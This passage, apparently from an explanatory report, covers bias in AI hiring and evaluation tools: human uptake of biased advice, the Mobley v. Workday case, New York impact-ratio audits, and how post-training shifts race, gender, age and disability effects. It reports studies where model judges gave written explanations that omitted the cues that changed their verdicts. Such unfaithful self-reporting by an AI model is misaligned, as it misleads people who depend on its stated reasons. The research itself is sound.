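| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

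The paper's headline figure of 90% comes from the extreme advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi attribute it to moderately biased advice, but the highest figure for that was about 77%.

Participants had to choose three of the four qualified men, so the advice mainly affected which one they left out. Even 90% therefore does not mean that they rejected nearly all the candidates the advice disfavoured. With extreme advice in favour of White candidates for well-paid jobs, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. With moderate advice the chances were 87.5% and 62.5%, and with no advice all four had about a 75% chance.

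The evidence that biased advice changed people's choices is much stronger than the evidence that people copied the moderate bias almost exactly. Wilson and colleagues infer the close match from the lack of a significant difference between people's choices and the advice, but the estimates are too imprecise to show it. For low-paid jobs, even the 12-point difference between no advice and balanced advice was not significant.

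### Attempts to reduce the effect

Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test detects associations, in this case between race and social status, by measuring how quickly people sort words and pictures. Companies use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first led participants to select about 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job.

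That result is weak evidence for a remedy. The effect of task order differed significantly between well-paid and badly paid jobs, but none of the direct comparisons was significant. The reported effect also pools all trials, including those without advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist a biased recommendation. For Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing them less often for badly paid jobs.

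Distrusting the advice did not reliably protect people either. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when extreme advice followed racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the more familiar bias. This analysis was exploratory, as was the finding that hiring experience made no clear difference.

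The participants had little reason to overrule the advice. The candidates were about equally good, so following it did not mean choosing weaker ones, and three recommendations are too few to reveal a pattern. Professional recruiters who see hundreds might notice one. The simulated bias was also far larger than the gaps of 1 to 3 percentage points found in most of the hiring audits. If recruiters simply copy a model, their decisions would have about the same gap as the model's, but a gap that small would be harder to notice.

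### A software company as the employer's agent

Biased advice also raises the question of who is legally responsible for it. The best-known US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company on 21 February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

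Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, so a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate rejecting or advancing applicants to its software. Selling a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's own criteria would not make a vendor an agent, but Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision.

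Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical tool that secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. If the vendor knew this and the employers didn't, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless agents could be held liable. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, one of the colleges in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks, though the models there favoured its alumni.

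The order dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally, but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but excludes a protected group more often, whether or not anyone intended it to. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

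### The 2026 rulings and the age claim

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from California. Lin also let a disability claim proceed, which alleges that the tools penalise signs of illness such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it, and did not rule on whether the tools treated those applicants fairly.

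The age claim is proceeding separately as a collective action, which each person must opt in to join. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Workday reportedly asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a small site, but it links to the motion and cites a Reuters report. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) also describes the motion, and both articles give a hearing date of 9 March 2027.

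According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison would be more informative if it included rejection rates, because both groups of employers could reject applicants but at very different rates.

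### What the case has not established

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and the case does not establish that a language model made the decisions. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but a simple rule that checks for a required qualification could reject an applicant just as fast. The three disputed features match résumés to job postings or find past applicants for recruiters, and the public accounts do not identify the type of model behind them. Workday told HR Dive that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

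Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs can't check this claim against its bias-testing data. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects those data, as the same three lawyers explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (2026).

### Calculating an impact ratio

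New York City requires employers to publish some results. Its Local Law 144 bars them from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Mills describes the law as still carrying penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day in November 2026. Under the final rule by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023), the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The impact ratio compares this with the rate for the most selected group:

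impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool screens 800 people with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

The tool selected 42.5% of Black applicants and 45% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.94. It selected 40% of men and 47.5% of women, a ratio of 0.84. Only the rates for combined groups of race and sex show how badly Black men did. The city requires all three calculations, so its audit could detect the pattern An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 if the effect were large enough.

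The usual benchmark is the federal four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as initial evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that the selection method is related to the job. New York's law sets no minimum ratio and, according to DCWP's guidance, requires no specific action on the results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Applying the formula to earlier results shows how much bias the four-fifths rule tolerates.

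| Experiment | Lower rate | Higher rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US employers (Kline and colleagues) | 23.0% (Black) | 25.1% (White) | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (Gao and colleagues) | 90% (Black) | 92% (White) | 0.98 |
| Mistral Small, Meta prompt with a legal reminder (Karvonen and Marks) | 29.7% (White) | 44.1% (Black) | 0.67 |
| People given moderate advice favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs (Wilson and colleagues) | 62.5% (other groups) | 87.5% (White) | 0.71 |

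The discrimination that Kline and colleagues found among large employers would easily pass a test based on the ratio. The ratio can also indicate discrimination where there is none, because an audit of real applicants, unlike a correspondence experiment, doesn't hold qualifications constant. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, two of the main grounds in Mobley's case.

### Cues that the law does not protect

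US employment law prohibits discrimination based on characteristics including race, sex, religion, national origin, disability and age (for people 40 or over). It protects White applicants and men too, so the preferences for Black-coded names and for women in many newer models are also a legal risk. An applicant who lost an interview because their résumé came second in a list, or because they used a different chatbot from the employer's, would have no discrimination claim on that ground alone.

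A tool can have a severe position bias and still get a perfect impact ratio. Suppose it advances 60% of the applicants in the first half of a list and 20% of those in the second half, so being in the first half triples an applicant's chances. If two groups of 50 are spread evenly through the list, the tool advances 40% of each, and the impact ratio is 1.

The audit detects something only if one group tends to appear earlier, as might happen in an alphabetical list, since common surnames differ between ethnic groups. The gap between two groups, A and B, is then:

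gap = (share of A in the first half − share of B in the first half) × (first-half rate − second-half rate)

If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are in the first half of the list, the tool advances 44% of group A and 36% of group B. The gap is 0.2 × 40, or 8 percentage points. The ratio is 0.82, which would pass the four-fifths rule despite the uneven list.

The same formula applies to self-preference if "first half" is replaced with "used the employer's model". In simulations by Xu and colleagues, summaries written by the same model that evaluated them were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. An audit by race and sex would show no gap from this if every group used that model equally often. If one group used it less, perhaps because the model charges a fee, the advantage could become a disparate impact. An employer would then struggle to argue that an applicant's choice of chatbot,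 or place in a list, was related to the job.

New York's required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can add a test for these cues. Running the same applications again in reverse order would expose position bias without any data on race or sex. Self-preference is harder to test, because the auditor needs versions of each application that contain the same facts but come from different writers.

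## Whether these biases have a common cause

An auditor can test for each bias separately, but a developer who wants to remove them needs to know whether they have a common cause. If models are generally bad at ignoring irrelevant cues, improving their judgement should reduce all the biases. If each bias has its own cause, fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

Three explanations each fit some of the evidence, and more than one could be true. The weak-standard explanation is that models lack a firm standard for merit, so any available cue can change a close decision. If this is right, a model sensitive to one cue should be sensitive to others, and demographic effects should shrink as a model gets better at recognising good candidates.

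Under the training explanation, race and gender biases develop differently from other biases. Models learn associations about race and gender from human writing, and post-training then weakens or reverses them. If so, models should favor White applicants before post-training, as employers do, and post-training should change the effects of race and gender more than the effects of other traits.

The way language models process text may explain order bias and self-preference. Most chat models process each word using only the words before it, so the first CV can affect how they process the second, but not the reverse. Some writing is also more predictable to them. Both features could affect a verdict regardless of who the candidates are, so these biases should vary independently of racial and gender gaps.

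### Models before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and its post-trained version. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten such pairs. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés, covering 177 US occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status outright.

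Wang and colleagues estimated how much gender, race and disability each changed the log odds of selection, and they conclude that post-training amplifies the role of all three. Post-training raised the advantage of being a woman from 0.026 to 0.126, the advantage of being Black from 0.019 to 0.096, and the penalty for a disability from 0.035 to 0.087.

Much of this increase may reflect a more general change. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training also raised the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. When a model chooses less randomly, all its estimated preferences grow on this scale, including the justified ones. Comparing each trait with a year of work experience, which added 0.094 before post-training and 0.399 after it, largely removes that effect:

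| Trait | Worth before post-training | Worth after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +0.27 years of experience | +0.32 years |
| Being Black | +0.20 years | +0.24 years |
| Having a disability | −0.37 years | −0.22 years |

On this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by about a fifth instead of fivefold, and the disability penalty shrank. The result depends somewhat on the qualification used for comparison, as the advantage for women grew by 10% relative to education and by 48% relative to technology skills.

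Wang and colleagues link the disability penalty to the post-training examples. In the safety examples for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2, disability came up slightly less often than race or gender. Examples advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. But the comparison covers only three groups, and the researchers did not retrain the model on a more balanced set, so the finding doesn't show that the shortage caused the penalty.

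*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used names instead of stated race and gender, and found less change. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models released in 2025 or later. Each model chose between two short profiles, one of which had a name from the lists by Kline and colleagues and a graduation year that suggested the candidate's age. The researchers ran every comparison ten times in each order.

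On average, post-training moved the models 1.5 percentage points towards Black-named candidates and 1.1 points towards women. The racial shift disappeared without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions favoured White names by about 7 points and whose post-trained versions were close to neutral. Without Nemotron Nano 3, the gender shift fell to 0.5 points.

These results fit poorly with the training explanation, because most of the base models did not share employers' bias. Only three of the ten significantly favoured White names, and none significantly favoured men. The base models in the other study also slightly favoured women and Black candidates. Recent base models may have learned these preferences from chatbot answers on the web, but neither team tested that.

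The most consistent change was a penalty for age. Post-training moved the models 3.6 points further against candidates over 45, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. If developers had simply overcorrected in favour of legally protected groups, older candidates should have gained too. The models may have inferred outdated skills from the graduation year, and each profile gave only one job title, which left them little evidence to the contrary.

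The hiring results also count against the weak-standard explanation, because the post-trained models responded more to qualifications than the base models did, but no less to identity. Qualifications accounted for 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices, while the share due to race, gender and age barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.6%.

Bone and colleagues also tested Olmo after each stage of post-training. The age penalty doubled from about 5 points to about 10 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and changed little afterwards. The same stage removed a 2-point preference for Black names. But Wang and colleagues, who measured the internal effect of a stated race in a closely related version of Olmo, found that post-training made the word "Black" favour selection more strongly. Post-training can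 therefore change the effect of a stated race differently from the effect of a name.

Post-training can also add a general preference without removing existing stereotypes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), models wrote about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. The odds that a model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.14 times the base model's after the last stage. The base model's associations between women and particular jobs persisted. Similarly, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* reports that instruction tuning raised the expertise shown in models' answers but left the ranking of demographic groups largely the same.

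The training method matters for embedding models too. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compares versions of one such model adapted for recruitment. Knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another, clearly increased gender bias, while training the same starting model on binary labels made no detectable difference.

### Several biases in the same models

The study of author labels by Marioriyad and colleagues offers some support for the weak-standard explanation, because it tested several cues on the same six judges. When judging stories, Gemma, Qwen and Claude 3 Haiku reacted more than GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama to the date, to the author's age, and to whether the author was a human or a model. The judges split in nearly the same way on the author's education. The correlations between these four effects, calculated from the paper's tables, range from 0.29 to 0.86.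 Six judges are too few for precise estimates, but some judges seem more easily swayed by labels in general.

Race and gender do not clearly follow this pattern. Their effects on the six judges were too small to compare, and in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, the racial and gender gaps were correlated only when the oldest model was included.

Order bias also seems to vary independently of gender bias. The preference for the first-listed person was about half as large in the later study of promotions, loans and other benefits as in Rozado's CV comparisons, while the preference for women was almost the same. The studies used different models and tasks, so this is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues found that order had almost no average effect on résumé choices before or after post-training, although opposite position preferences in different models may have cancelled out.

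This independence fits the processing explanation, but none of these experiments traced position bias to a mechanism inside a model. A fixed preference for one position can't fully explain the bias, because the models Yin and colleagues tested tended to choose the first of two strong CVs and the second of two weak ones. The cause of self-preference is also unclear, because tests of recognition and predictability have given conflicting results.

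Names, order and other cues mostly change close decisions. This doesn't favour the weak-standard explanation over others, because a small bias from any source will change only close decisions. The closeness of a decision helps to explain when a cue matters, but it doesn't explain why the cue favours women or the first CV.

A better test is whether the models rely more on identity when evidence of merit is removed. Some résumés in the study by Wang and colleagues had no work experience. Among these candidates, the post-trained models' preference for women fell from 0.136 to 0.096 in log odds, while the penalty for disability rose from 0.072 to 0.121. If models used any available cue to fill a gap in the evidence, both effects should have grown. The models seem to respond to what each trait suggests about a candidate, not just to the presence of a cue.

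### What written explanations reveal

If a model's explanations showed why it reached its verdicts, researchers could use them to identify the cause of a bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether they do. Five small open models compared summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was clearly better. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by older software, then reversed the labels.

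The explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict did not. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible, the paper gives average changes of 0.75 to 0.81. These figures are doubtful. The paper defines the distance as

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

so a distance of 0.78 requires a cosine of −0.56. Two explanations of the same choice are very unlikely to point in such opposite directions. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

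Any change to a prompt can alter the reply, so a change in wording alone doesn't prove that a model made up its reasons. Whether the new wording matched the label is a more useful measure. It matched in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but in no more than about 10% of the other three models'. For Mistral and Llama, an uninformative badge had about as much effect as the labels.

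It is less clear that the labels changed the verdicts. When the researchers added labels to a simple prompt, all of the movement in verdicts was towards the summary that the labels were supposed to favour. When they reversed the labels, almost none of the movement was towards the newly favoured summary. A judge that followed the labels should have moved towards the favoured summary both times. A general shift towards one of the two summaries whenever the prompt included labels would fit these results better. The measure gives only the share of the movement in each direction, not its size, and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

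Tapwal and colleagues also tried an evidence-first prompt as a remedy, which requires the judge to quote evidence before choosing. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then scores the summaries from those notes, which it can't change. The judges called the paraphrases a tie 82% to 94% of the time with this prompt, but almost never with the simple prompt, which also allowed ties. When the researchers corrected false labels after a verdict, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the simple prompt and 5% to 22% with the evidence-first prompt.

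The same remedy reduced the influence of padding and confident wording. Each moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary with the simple prompt, but at most 2% when the judge fixed its evidence first. Asking the judge to consider the same four criteria without fixing the evidence increased the effect to between 8% and 14%. A remedy that works against several cues supports the weak-standard explanation better than any single bias does. But some of the improvement comes from the extra ties, and the researchers did not test race or gender.

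Explanations in the label study often left out influential cues, and Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions in explanations of loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one version of an applicant and an acceptable risk for the other.

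### The main cues compared

The sizes in this table are on different scales, so they do not rank the cues by importance. "Points" means percentage points.

| Cue | Usual direction | Typical size | Do explanations mention it? | Remedy with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from a name | Towards Black names in most models since 2024 | Callback gap of 0 to 3 points, or up to about 12 with company text | Rarely | Activation editing, in open models |
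| Gender, from a name | Towards women in hiring, towards men in pay | Callback gap of 0 to 6 points; pay gap of 1% to 3% in most tests | Rarely | Activation editing for hiring; none tested for pay |
| Age, from graduation year | Against older candidates | 1 to 13 points in selection rate | Not tested | None tested |
| Order | Often towards the first item | 27-point lead in CV choices; 1% to 6% of verdicts for 2026 judges | Judges cite other reasons | Run both orders and combine the results |
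| Padding | Towards longer text in older judges, against it in newer ones | 1% to 19% of verdicts | Sometimes, in small models | Fix the evidence first, in small models |
| Model-written summary | Towards the judge's own text over human text | 67 to 82 points in larger models | Not tested | Majority vote, which may only add noise |
| Author's education, from a label | Towards educated authors | 8 to 74 points on stories | Usually not | Remove the label |
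| University, on a research paper | Towards prestigious institutions | About 1% of the score | Sometimes | Remove author details |

### What the remedies imply

A remedy can work without revealing the cause of a bias. Running a comparison in both orders cancels position bias on average, whether the bias comes from how a model processes text or from its uncertainty about merit. Deleting a name likewise removes its effect, whatever the cause of that effect. The evidence-first prompt is more informative about the cause because it leaves the cue in place and changes how the judge reaches its verdict.

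Deleting names can also fail to remove a bias even when its cause is the same, as in Karvonen and Marks's college test. Their edit to the model reduced the gaps in that test, although they derived the edit from names and stated race. This suggests that the model processes names, stated race and colleges in partly the same way, even though their effects on decisions can differ. It doesn't show that the model processes order or length in that way too.

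Whether an edit for race would also change a model's gender bias depends on how the two traits relate inside the model. Let u_r and u_g be the directions for race and gender, each of length 1. If the edit moves an activation by an amount m along the race direction, its score for gender changes by

m × (u_r · u_g)

If the race and gender directions are at right angles, their dot product is zero and editing race leaves the gender score the same. If the dot product is 0.3, a race edit of size 1.2 also moves the gender score by 0.36. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together, so their results don't show what either edit would do alone. A change in one score may also leave the decision the same, because later parts of the model may not use that score.

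A remedy can even make another bias worse, as Soumik's combined prompt did with length bias.

### Shared causes and different harms

Two biases with the same cause can still do different amounts of harm. Suppose one screening tool selects for interview 55% of the applicants in the first half of a list and 45% of those in the second half. Another selects 55% of one racial group and 45% of another. Someone who sends 20 applications to employers that use the first tool can expect 10 interviews, provided that each list is in random order. With the second tool, members of one group can expect 11 and members of the other 9. Both tools treat individual applicants unfairly, but only the second puts the same people at a disadvantage with every employer that uses it.

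Widespread use of similar models makes this worse. Bone and colleagues measured how often at least nine of their ten models would usually reject the same candidate. The rate rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. Among the post-trained models, it was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. An older applicant whom one model rejects is therefore less likely than a younger one to get a different decision from another model.

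How much the direction of a bias matters depends on why discrimination is wrong, which experiments on the causes of bias can't settle. If discrimination is wrong because it judges people by their group, a preference for Black-named applicants is as objectionable as a preference for White-named ones. If it is wrong mainly because it adds to an existing disadvantage, the penalties for age and disability are more serious than a preference for Black-named applicants.
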